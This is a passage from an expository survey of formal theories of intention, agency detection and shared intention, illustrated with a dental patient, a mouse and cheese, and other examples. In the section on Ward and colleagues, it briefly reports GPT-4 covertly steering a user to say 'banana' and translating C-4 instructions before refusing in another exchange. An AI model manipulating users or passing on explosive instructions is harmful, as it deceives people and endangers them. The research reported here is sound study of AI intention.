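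Another approach, stit logic, starts from what an agent brings about. "Stit" is short for "seeing to it that", and the logic goes back to work by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff in 1988. A moment is the state of the world at one time, and a history is a complete course of events that passes through a series of moments. Many histories can pass through the same moment, because the future is open. An agent's options at that moment divide these histories into groups called choice cells. By choosing, she limits the future to the histories in one cell, though usually not to a single history.

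Suppose that Ana is in the dentist's chair and can stay or leave. The dentist has already committed himself to drilling if she stays. (If he could still refuse, Ana could not guarantee the filling alone.) Four histories are possible:

| History | Ana's choice | Tooth gets filled | Drilling hurts | Rain at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Stay | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Leave | No | No | Yes |
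| 4 | Leave | No | No | No |

In the version of stit that Meyer and colleagues present, which comes from Brian Chellas, Ana sees to it that *p* if *p* is true in every history in the cell she chooses. If she stays, she sees to it that the tooth gets filled, but not that it rains, because only one of the two histories in her cell includes rain. Unfortunately, she also sees to it that the tooth was decayed, since that is true in every history there is. John Horty and Belnap therefore added a second condition in 1995, that *p* was not already settled:

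[Ana dstit] *p* = [Ana stit] *p* ∧ ¬Settled *p*

The "d" stands for "deliberative". A proposition *p* is settled at a moment if it is true in every history through that moment. The decay no longer counts, because it was settled before Ana chose.

The drilling hurts in both histories in which she stays and in neither of the others, so she still sees to the pain, just as she sees to the filling. This is correct as an account of what she brings about, since she could have avoided the pain by leaving, but it means that an account of intention has to add something about her state of mind.

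*Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea* (Broersen, 2010) adds operators for knowledge and obligation to stit to represent legal categories such as "knowingly" performing a criminal act, recklessness and strict liability. Ana knows that she is seeing to it that the drilling hurts, so she does it knowingly. Broersen's later *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011) begins with the finer distinctions that lawyers draw, including a textbook's five degrees of intent in American criminal law. Jeremy Bentham called effects like the pain Ana causes *obliquely* intentional, because the agent foresees them, and reserved *directly* intentional for effects whose prospect helped to move the agent to act.

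Caroline Semmling and Heinrich Wansing added intention to stit in 2008. They represent Ana's intentions as a collection of propositions instead of a single set of worlds, and they place few constraints on that collection. They do assume that anyone who intends something also intends whatever it entails. So if every history in the model that contains the filling also contains the pain, it again follows that Ana intends the pain.

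### Repairing the logic

Cohen and Levesque count the foreseen pain among Ana's goals but not her intentions, because an intention must be a persistent goal. Suppose a colleague tells Ana on Wednesday that some fillings don't hurt. She is no longer certain that hers will, so she can choose courses of events in which it doesn't, and the pain stops being a goal. Because she dropped it without believing either that she had already felt the pain or that she never would, it was not a persistent goal, and so she never intended it.

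This works only if Ana stops being certain that the filling will hurt. If she remains certain until the dentist has finished, every course of events she chooses that includes the filling also includes the pain. She then keeps the goal of being hurt for as long as she keeps the goal of having the filling, so by the definition she intends both, even though being certain of pain isn't the same as aiming at it.

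Meyer and colleagues describe a different solution by Su and colleagues, who changed the underlying model of preference so that Ana can prefer the filling without preferring what she believes will follow. The drawback is that she can now also prefer to have the filling and be home by noon without preferring to have the filling.

Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein proposed a more selective restriction in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* (2023). As Khaitovich and Özgün explain it, an intention is an answer to the question the agent is deciding. This question, or decision problem, divides the possible worlds into cells, each of which is a complete solution. Someone travelling to a railway station might consider the bus, the tram and walking. If the bus and the tram leave from the same stop, she can settle on a partial solution, "bus or tram", and choose between them at the stop.

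In the second of Beddor and Goldstein's two versions, Ana intends a simple statement *p* if it meets two conditions:

- *p* is true in every world in *C*;
- each cell of her decision problem settles whether *p* is true.

Ana is deciding whether to have the filling, so her problem divides the possible worlds into two cells: those in which she has it and those in which she doesn't. The filling is painless in some worlds in the first cell, even if she is certain that it will actually hurt. That cell therefore doesn't settle whether she will be in pain, and she does not intend the pain. Unlike Cohen and Levesque's repair, this one gives the right answer however certain she is.

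It fails when two statements are true in exactly the same worlds, because a partition of worlds cannot distinguish them. Khaitovich and Özgün give two examples in which someone knows that two such statements are equivalent but intends only one of them. In the first, a dental patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50%. When he agrees to treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but not to lose them with a 50% chance. In the second, a monarch necessarily spends tax money on official ceremonies. A citizen intends to pay her taxes to stay out of trouble. She knows that she pays them if and only if the monarch spends her payment on ceremonies, but she doesn't intend him to do that.

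Their explanation is that people can intend only what they believe they control. The citizen controls whether she pays, but not what the monarch does with the money. A third example depends on what the agent is paying attention to. A customer asks a ticket clerk for train (2;13). The clerk knows this train leaves platform 2 at 13:00, but he is looking for a ticket with the right number, so he doesn't intend to send the customer to any particular platform.

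Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as basic objects, not as ways of dividing up worlds. Their model specifies which problems each statement helps solve. Ana intends *p* if *p* is true in every world in *C* and helps solve the problem she is working on. Two statements that are true in the same worlds can help solve different problems, so she can intend one without the other. Logicians call a logic that can distinguish such statements *hyperintensional*.

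The logic keeps several principles:

- Consistency: if Ana intends *p*, she does not intend not-*p*.
- Agglomeration: if she intends *p* and intends *q*, she intends both together, and the reverse also holds.
- Restricted closure: if she intends *p*, and *p* necessarily implies *q*, she also intends *q*, provided that *q* helps to solve her problem.

Not everyone accepts agglomeration. Steven Sverdlik objects that it pushes people towards "one enormous compound intention" covering everything they plan to do.

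A more serious difficulty is deciding what belongs to a problem. Suppose the surgery charges extra for the stronger anaesthetic and Ana decides to do without it. Whether the filling will hurt now seems to be part of what she is deciding, and it hurts in every world in *C*. If the pain does belong to her problem, she intends it, though she only wanted to save money. Khaitovich and Özgün can reply that she is deciding whether to pay, not whether to be in pain. Their logic allows this reply but gives no rule for when it is correct, so a modeller who wants the right answer has to know already which effects Ana is aiming at.

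### Would she still do it?

A causal model can be used to work out the answer from what Ana wants. It consists of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Let *A* be 1 if Ana has the filling and 0 if she stays at home. Let *F* stand for whether the tooth gets filled, *P* for whether she feels the drill, and *R* for whether the ache stops. Then *F* = *A*, *P* = *A*, and *R* depends on *F* and on whether the ache comes from decay, which is set outside the model.

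Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting *P* to 1 while *A* is 0 describes a situation in which Ana stays at home and feels the drill anyway. This will never happen, but the model still specifies what else would be true if it did, so it can separate two effects that always occur together.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use interventions to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if she would not have performed the act had it made no difference to that effect. They assume that she maximises expected utility, and use this to work out what she would have done. To test an effect *O* of an act *a*, they fix *O* as *a* would have made it, and ask whether some alternative *b* is then at least as good:

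*EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*b*, with *O* fixed as it would be under *a*)

In Ana's earlier calculation, the filling was worth 70 (90 for the chance of a cure, minus 10 each for the fee and the pain), and staying at home was worth 0. The table shows how staying at home compares with getting the filling if one of the filling's effects will occur either way.

| Effect that occurs anyway | Expected utility of staying at home | Ana's choice | Is the effect intended? |
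|---|---|---|---|
| A filled tooth | 90 | Stay at home | Yes |
| The same chance of relief | 90 | Stay at home | Yes |
| Pain from the drill | −10 | Have the filling | No |
| The fee | −10 | Have the filling | No |

If Ana's tooth were going to fill itself, she would have no reason to go to the dentist. If she were going to feel the drill whether or not she went, she would still want the filling. So she intends the filling as a means and relief as an end, and the pain is a side effect even though she is certain she will feel it.

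Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had to refine the test for people who have more than one sufficient reason to act. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He wants both of them dead, and either death would be reason enough for him to do it. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing the deaths one at a time would imply that he intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of effects that would leave him with no reason to act if all of them were guaranteed. Here the set contains both deaths, but it would contain only Rufus's if Louis wanted only Rufus dead.

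The result also depends on which alternatives the modeller considers. Suppose a philanthropist, Daniel, gains one unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics, and programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics. Running either programme reduces his utility by one unit, so he chooses programme 1, which is worth 8 to him. If we compare it with programme 2, the test implies that he intended to support only the schools, because he would switch to programme 2, then worth 9, if the five schools were guaranteed whatever he did. If we compare programme 1 with doing nothing, the test implies that he intended to support both, because he would give it up only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second comparison because doing nothing is the natural default, but they admit that there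 may not always be an obvious choice.

The choice of variables matters even more. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and the man dying, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if one variable covers both, the bystander intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend the single variable for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is reasonable as psychology but awkward for a definition they want to use in judging moral responsibility, since a defendant could benefit from drawing fine distinctions.

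### Policies and machines

An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if it happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner account for this by saying that the agent intends only the best result he considers possible.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) show in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this rule goes wrong when luck affects the result. For example, a program might recommend videos to maximise viewing time. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program a higher score than its recommendations can achieve. The program has no influence over whether users fall asleep. But because a sleeping user is the best possible result, the rule implies that the program intends users to fall asleep and does not intend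 the ordinary viewing that it chooses its recommendations to produce.

Ward and colleagues instead test whether an agent intends a particular outcome in particular circumstances. On their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another option would be just as good once it guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose some toothaches would have stopped by Friday without treatment, and Ana's is one of them. She wanted relief, but she doesn't intentionally cause it by having the filling. More generally, they prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if she is an actual cause of it in her own model of the world.

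The options in their definition are policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation, so a single policy can cover many acts, such as all of a program's recommendations. But the definition applies only to one choice of policy. It does not cover agents that make several separate decisions, which Ward and colleagues leave for future work.

They also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to something that affects her utility. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which he doesn't care about. The car's destruction isn't on such a path, so a causal diagram is enough to show that it was a side effect. In Ana's case, the pain from the filling is on such a path because it matters to her, so only her utilities can show that she didn't intend it.

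Because an observer often doesn't know an agent's utilities, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The test agrees with the original definition if the agent always finds the best policy and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. Related methods use similar interventions to discover which parts of a system are agents.

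Their main illustration reinterprets experiments by di Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level. By the behavioural test, it had not intended to get the coin, or at least the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route, so it passes the test.

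Ward and colleagues also present sample exchanges with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's message already mentioned a banana, but tried again when the message mentioned an apple. In another exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

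These exchanges are only illustrations and do not show how often GPT-4 responds in each way. The C-4 exchange also shows a general weakness of testing a language model by telling it that an outcome has already occurred. The added sentence both guarantees the outcome and gives the model new information, so the model's answer may change for either reason. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead applies the definition to an algorithm's design, and counts an outcome as intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome.

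### The chairman and the environment

In all of these models, what an agent intends depends on what she believes and wants. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) found that people's judgements about intentional action also depend on whether a side effect is good or bad.

Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the predicted effect follows. Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he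 helped it intentionally. A second experiment with 42 people, about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire to capture a hill, gave similar figures of 77% and 30%.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test implies that the chairman intends neither effect, because he would start the programme whatever it did to the environment. Knobe's results don't refute the test directly, since he asked whether the chairman acted *intentionally*, not whether he *intended* the harm. In later studies, far fewer people agreed that harming the environment was the chairman's intention. Bratman's example of the ambidextrous player had already given philosophers a reason to separate the two questions. But Knobe's results do count against any definition of intentional action that uses only the agent's beliefs and goals and is meant to match people's judgments.

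Knobe concluded that moral judgement is part of how the concept of intentional action works. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman replied that it affects only how people use the word "intentionally". They argued that saying the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally would suggest he is not to blame, so people who want to blame him avoid saying it. Others think that anger at the chairman distorts judgements that would otherwise be based on his state of mind. Liane Young and colleagues (2006) tested this idea with patients whose brain damage had blunted their emotional responses, and found the same difference between harm and help. This makes anger an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out Adams and Steadman's, since someone can want to assign blame without feeling much emotion.

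Edouard Machery (2008) argued that the difference need not be moral. In his stories, a thirsty man orders the largest smoothie in a shop. In one version, he is told that it now costs a dollar more and says that he doesn't care, and 95% of participants said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. In the other, he is told that it comes in a commemorative cup and gives the same reply, but only 45% said that he got the cup intentionally. Machery explains this by proposing that people think of a cost as taken on intentionally for the sake of a benefit. If he is right, most people should say that Ana underwent the pain of the filling intentionally, even though nobody thinks she intended it.

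## Inferring agency and goals from behaviour

Ana's dentist doesn't know Ana's utilities, but she can infer what Ana wants from seeing her arrive, sit down and ask for a stronger anaesthetic. Inferring the goals of a spider, a firm or a program is harder, because it may not be clear whether it has goals at all. Several researchers have turned these inferences into calculations, usually starting from Dennett's intentional stance.

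### Definition or evidence

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics. The physical stance is better for a falling stone. Supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing, because we still need Newton's laws to explain why it follows a parabola. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives an example where the intentional stance is better, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which chooses moves from the position on the board. A mechanical description would be an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

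In a passage that List quotes, Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". List objects that this makes agency depend largely on the observer. He treats a successful intentional explanation as evidence of agency, not as what constitutes it, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but isn't the ability itself.

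The two views differ when an observer can calculate Ana's every movement from the positions of her atoms. He would have no use for the intentional stance, so on a simple reading of Dennett's definition, Ana would be an agent for her dentist but not for him. On List's view, she is an agent either way. A follower of Dennett can reply that this observer would miss a real pattern, since he would have no reason to group the different movements that could have taken Ana to the surgery. This is a good reply, but it makes agency depend on a pattern in Ana's behaviour rather than on what anyone finds useful, which is close to what List wanted.

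### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues compare how probable a system's behaviour would be if the system were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the system were a "device" that simply reacts to its inputs. The observer needs a record of the system's inputs and actions, a model of its surroundings, and lists of possible goals and mechanical rules. She weights each goal and rule by how plausible she finds it beforehand.

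For each goal, she works out the best moves and assumes that the system makes them apart from some errors. This gives the probability of the recorded behaviour under that goal. Let *G* be the weighted average of these probabilities over all the goals, and let *D* be the corresponding average over all the mechanical rules. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' theorem gives

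*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving round a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent would have the goal of reaching one of the balloons, while a device would follow a mechanical rule that set each move from the previous move and the kind of square in front. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach and the mechanical rules explained the route even less well. When it moved at random for 100 steps, it had a 92% probability of being a device, but the calculation allowed only those two categories.

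With this method, more observations cannot help distinguish a goal from a mechanical rule that predicts the same behaviour. In a simplified example, a mouse sits in the middle of three squares, and cheese appears sometimes on its left and sometimes on its right. The mouse always steps towards the cheese. Suppose the observer considers two goals, getting the cheese and avoiding it, and four mechanical rules: step left, step right, step towards the cheese and step away from it. If she weights them equally and ignores errors, *G* is 1/2 and *D* is 1/4, so the mouse is an agent with probability 2/3. After a thousand more trials the probability will still be 2/3, because the rule "step towards the cheese" predicts the same steps as the goal of getting it.

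Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this objection in general terms in *Discovering Agents*. In a simple setting, a mechanical description is so short that mentioning a goal can't improve on it. A goal is more useful in a maze, where it predicts the correct turn at every junction, while a reactive rule may need a separate instruction for each.

The answer also depends on which rules the observer counts as mechanical. In the most general version of Orseau and colleagues' method, any computer program can be a mechanical rule, and longer programs get less weight. One such program calculates the best moves for a goal and then makes them. Every agent can therefore also be described as a device, at somewhat greater length, which limits how strongly any amount of behaviour can favour the agent description over the device description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for their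 running time as well, which weakens this limit.

### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues raise another objection to judging a system only by what it does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so stop the water as well as anything could. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, whereas a plumber who wanted to block it would choose a bigger rock. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

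In their main example, the mouse stands on ice and has to choose a side without seeing the cheese. It has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenters then put the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should learn to choose left.

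Kenton and colleagues describe this experiment by adding mechanism variables to an ordinary causal model. An ordinary variable records what happens on one occasion, such as which way the mouse goes or whether it gets the cheese. A mechanism variable records the rule that connects an ordinary variable to its causes. Here the mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and how often the cheese is on each side. Experimenters have to keep a mechanism changed long enough for the mouse to learn about it. If they secretly moved the cheese just once, the mouse would still go the usual way.

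The inputs are a list of ordinary variables, a mechanism variable for each, and the results of experiments that set them to different values. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Change one variable while holding all but one of the others fixed, and draw an arrow if the remaining variable responds. The mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to where the cheese usually is.
2. Check what each response is for. If the cheese becomes equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. It still adapts to changes in how likely it is to get the cheese, provided that its choice makes a difference to where it ends up.
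3. Label a variable as a decision if its rule adapts in this way, and as a utility if the rule adapts for its sake.

The output is a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which of them belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under several assumptions. The most demanding is that agents always respond to a change in the best way available, so a mouse that fails to notice the ice has changed will look like one that doesn't care about cheese. The procedure also wrongly merges two agents that have exactly the same utility, because it has no way to separate their decisions.

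A thermostat fails this test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They reach the same conclusion about most programs that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts to new consequences but the finished program usually doesn't. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on how much of its history the experimenter includes. Adaptation can take minutes, as when Ana hears that the surgery has moved, or thousands of generations, as when a species adapts to a new climate.

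### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise this procedure because it requires labelling the mechanism variables by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer. They return to Dennett's idea and measure *how well* a goal predicts behaviour.

Their mouse can see the cheese, which is on either side with equal probability, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The inputs are this behaviour, a causal model of the situation and a possible utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that every agent is good at getting what it wants. For each level of success that the mouse could have, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it. In this example, all these behaviours have the form

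*q*(towards the cheese) = *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β).

If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β increases, it gets the cheese more reliably. They choose the value of β that best predicts what the mouse actually does, which is ln 2, since that makes *q* equal to 0.8. The output is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same figure for random guessing:

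(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible for a single choice between two moves. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can instead give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

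Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is always 0 for something the system can't affect. If the observer doesn't know the utility function, she takes the highest score among the utility functions she is willing to consider. For a mouse and a piece of cheese, there are only three: the mouse prefers to get the cheese, prefers not to, or doesn't care.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

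The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour need not be the one it is actually pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best way for a simulated agent to reach the corner of a windy grid without going over a cliff, using target areas of one to four squares. The agent's score for the goal of reaching the target fell as the target grew, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. But the highest score across all goals stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better than the real goal did.

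The mouse on the ice is a simpler example of the problem. Suppose it learns to choose the right-hand side. It may want the cheese, want to be in the right-hand square, or just like stepping to the right. The table shows what the mouse would choose under each goal after the experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left, and after they instead change the ice so that the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose.

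| What the mouse wants | Original set-up | Cheese moved to the left | Ice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese | Right | Left | Left |
| To be in the right-hand square | Right | Right | Left |
| To step to the right | Right | Right | Right |
| Nothing in particular | Either | Either | Either |

In the original set-up, all four goals fit the mouse's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure inherently confuses means and ends in this way. If a decision affects a result only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for that step as for the result. So a mouse that wants the cheese will seem at least as intent on being in the right-hand square. Moving the cheese separates these two goals, and changing the ice separates both from a liking for stepping right. The CoinRun program that Ward and colleagues discussed has the same problem, because reaching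 the coin and reaching the end of the level required the same behaviour until someone moved the coin.

No experiment can eliminate the last row, because if a mouse values every outcome equally, whatever it does is as good as anything else it could have done. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that for the same reason every variable in a causal model counts as an agent with a constant utility function. Describing a variable this way never leads to a false prediction because it doesn't lead to any predictions. They relate this to inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to recover goals from behaviour, where it is well known that behaviour doesn't generally determine a unique goal.

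Jørgensen and colleagues respond by defining a "non-trivial" agent as one whose policy changes between at least two settings. This excludes the rock in the pipe, but on its own it doesn't exclude the constant utility function, since an agent that values everything equally may change its policy for no reason. MacDermott and colleagues' measure always gives a constant utility function a score of 0, because such a function predicts the mouse no better than guessing.

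At the opposite extreme, a goal can fit behaviour too well. For any mouse that behaves predictably, we can invent a utility function that the mouse maximises perfectly, by giving 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over things other than the mouse's movements, such as where it ends up, and they mention that an observer could instead penalise complicated goals. Both restrictions are sensible, but they make the answer depend on the observer's list of things the mouse might care about. If the cheese is always on a warm plate and the list includes cheese but not warmth, a mouse seeking warmth will appear to be seeking cheese. If the list includes neither, the mouse may get a low score even though it has a definite goal.

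Restricting the goals doesn't help us identify beliefs either. A mouse that steps right may want the cheese and think it is on the right, or want to avoid the cheese and think it is on the left. Similarly, we can explain Ana's bets on whether her tooth was decayed by supposing she had different beliefs, if we also suppose she had different values. Experimenters can reduce this problem by controlling what the mouse can learn, but they still have to assume that it learned what the evidence showed.

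### Agency relative to a frame

All three methods require the observer to choose something in advance, such as a list of mechanical rules or a set of variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that no measurement of agency can avoid this. It starts from a common view of agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. On this view, an agent has to be separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. The paper holds that whether a system such as a thermostat is an agent depends on the choice of reference frame, whatever exact definition of agency people settle on.

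Whether a thermostat adapts to a heater that cools the room depends on what its boundary includes. The metal strip and switch alone don't adapt, but a system that also includes the engineers who design each new version does. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar effect in their own method. If the model includes the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the position as what the mouse values. If the model leaves out the mouse's choice, the procedure labels the position, which depends on that choice, as the decision.

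Agency can be relative to a frame and still be a matter of fact. A train passenger is in fact at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform. Similarly, it can be a fact that a thermostat doesn't adapt relative to a frame that leaves out its designers. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that frame-dependence supports Dennett against List. But the comparison with motion is imperfect, because physicists have a formula for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has an equivalent for agency. Two people who disagree about the thermostat may both be right relative to their own frames, but they have no rule for choosing between the frames when they have to decide, for example, who is responsible for a cold house.

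### How people infer goals

People seem to reason in a similar way from an early age. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. They repeated it until the infants lost interest. Then they removed the barrier and showed the small circle either making the same jump or going straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times, which suggests they found it more surprising. Infants in a control group had first seen the circle make the same jump when the barrier wasn't in its way, and they didn't look longer at the jump.

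The infants apparently expected the circle to take an efficient route to its goal, and to change route when the obstacle disappeared. Kenton and colleagues test for something similar, with ice in place of the barrier. But the infants may not have been taking the intentional stance in Dennett's full sense. Gergely and Csibra suggested that infants could relate an action to a goal and to the obstacles in its way without thinking about beliefs or desires.

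Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009) compared adults' judgements about a figure's goal with the predictions of a formal model. Participants watched the figure move through a simple maze with three marked destinations. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely the figure was to be heading for each destination. In the model, the researchers assumed that the figure would usually take an efficient route to its goal, and used Bayes' theorem to infer the goal from the route, a method they called inverse planning.

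The model's probabilities were close to the participants' ratings, especially in a version that allowed the figure to change goals on the way. A version with one fixed goal did worse because it had to treat a change of direction as a mistake. Orseau and colleagues later applied the same idea to their triangle. On one path the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, and their calculation classed it as an agent only if they allowed it to switch goals occasionally. But the participants in the maze experiment had only three destinations to consider. A neighbour who sees Ana leave the house on Friday has to think of the dentist before she can judge how likely it is that Ana is going there.

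## Shared intentions and joint commitments

Ana wants to take an old kitchen table to a charity shop. It is too heavy for one person, so Ben helps her carry it down the stairs and along the street. Ana and Ben are doing something together. Two strangers walking side by side to the same shop, each with a chair, would not be, even if they matched their pace to avoid colliding.

People can make the same movements whether they are acting together or separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example from John Searle in which people scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another occasion, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the participants intend. Philosophers use the term shared intention for whatever makes it true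 that several agents intend to do something together.

In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) first asks whether one mental state can have more than one subject. If it can, Ana and Ben may share an intention the way siblings share a parent. A second strategy is to look for a larger subject with smaller subjects as its parts. The *Glossary* for Butterfill's course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science gives the example of a Portuguese man o' war, an animal made up of other animals. The third and most popular strategy is to build the shared intention out of Ana's and Ben's separate intentions.

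### Acting on somebody else's wish

Ben has no interest in the table and may be carrying it only because Ana wants it gone. That may not be enough for them to be acting together.

In *Plural Action*, Schmid (2009) separates two claims that philosophers tend to treat as one. Intentional autonomy is the claim that each person's behaviour normally consists of his or her own actions. Motivational autarky is the claim that any explanation of what a person does must ultimately appeal to that person's own desires or other pro-attitudes. Joint action requires intentional autonomy. If Ana carried a table by moving Ben's arms by remote control, she would be carrying it by herself, using his arms as a tool.

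Schmid doubts that agency requires autarky, the condition that people act only on their own desires. His example is a man who moves up on a park bench so that a stranger can sit down. The man may move just because *she* wants to sit, without wanting company, wanting to please her, or caring about the rules of politeness. Schmid compares him with a man who moves along the bench to get out of the sun. The desire to cool down explains that move, and nobody thinks the man also needs a desire to have his desires satisfied. Schmid sees no reason to demand an extra desire when the wish is somebody else's. In both cases, the man forms his own intention to move, so the action is his.

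The economist Amartya Sen had made a related point about rational choice in "Rational Fools" (1977), where he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you ill, and you try to stop the torture, you act from sympathy. If knowing about it leaves you no worse off, but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. Sen later made the stronger claim that people sometimes act on goals that are not their own. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he describes an airline passenger who pulls down the window blind so that his neighbour can play a computer game that the passenger considers silly. Pettit objected that the passenger must have made letting his neighbour play one of his own goals, at least for the moment.

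Humeans about motivation can say the same about the man on the bench. If a desire is any state that the world has to fit, he had one as soon as he was disposed to make room. This reply is hard to refute, but it makes autarky almost trivial, because any intentional action will then reveal a desire. Schmid's comparison also has a weakness, since two people on the same bench may both see that the stranger wants to sit and only one of them moves, so something about that person must explain the difference. Whoever is right, Ben doesn't need any prior wish to see the table in the shop. He does need to intend something, but it is harder to say what he must intend.

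### Bratman's conditions

Bratman (2014) uses his planning theory to explain shared intention. He describes a set of connected individual intentions that he considers sufficient for a shared one, but leaves open whether people could share an intention in some other way.

Ana and Ben each intend *that they carry the table*. Means-end coherence therefore requires Ana to take the steps she believes are necessary for this, including any that help Ben, and consistency rules out plans that would get in his way. If she instead intended only to lift her own end and merely predicted that Ben would lift his, her plan would give her no reason to warn him about a loose stair she noticed behind him.

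Their intentions must also interlock, which means that each intends the carrying to come about partly through the other's intention. Bratman contrasts this with a man who intends that he and another person go to San Francisco, and plans to do it by throwing the other person into the boot of his car. The two don't share an intention to go, because his plan doesn't depend on the other person's intention.

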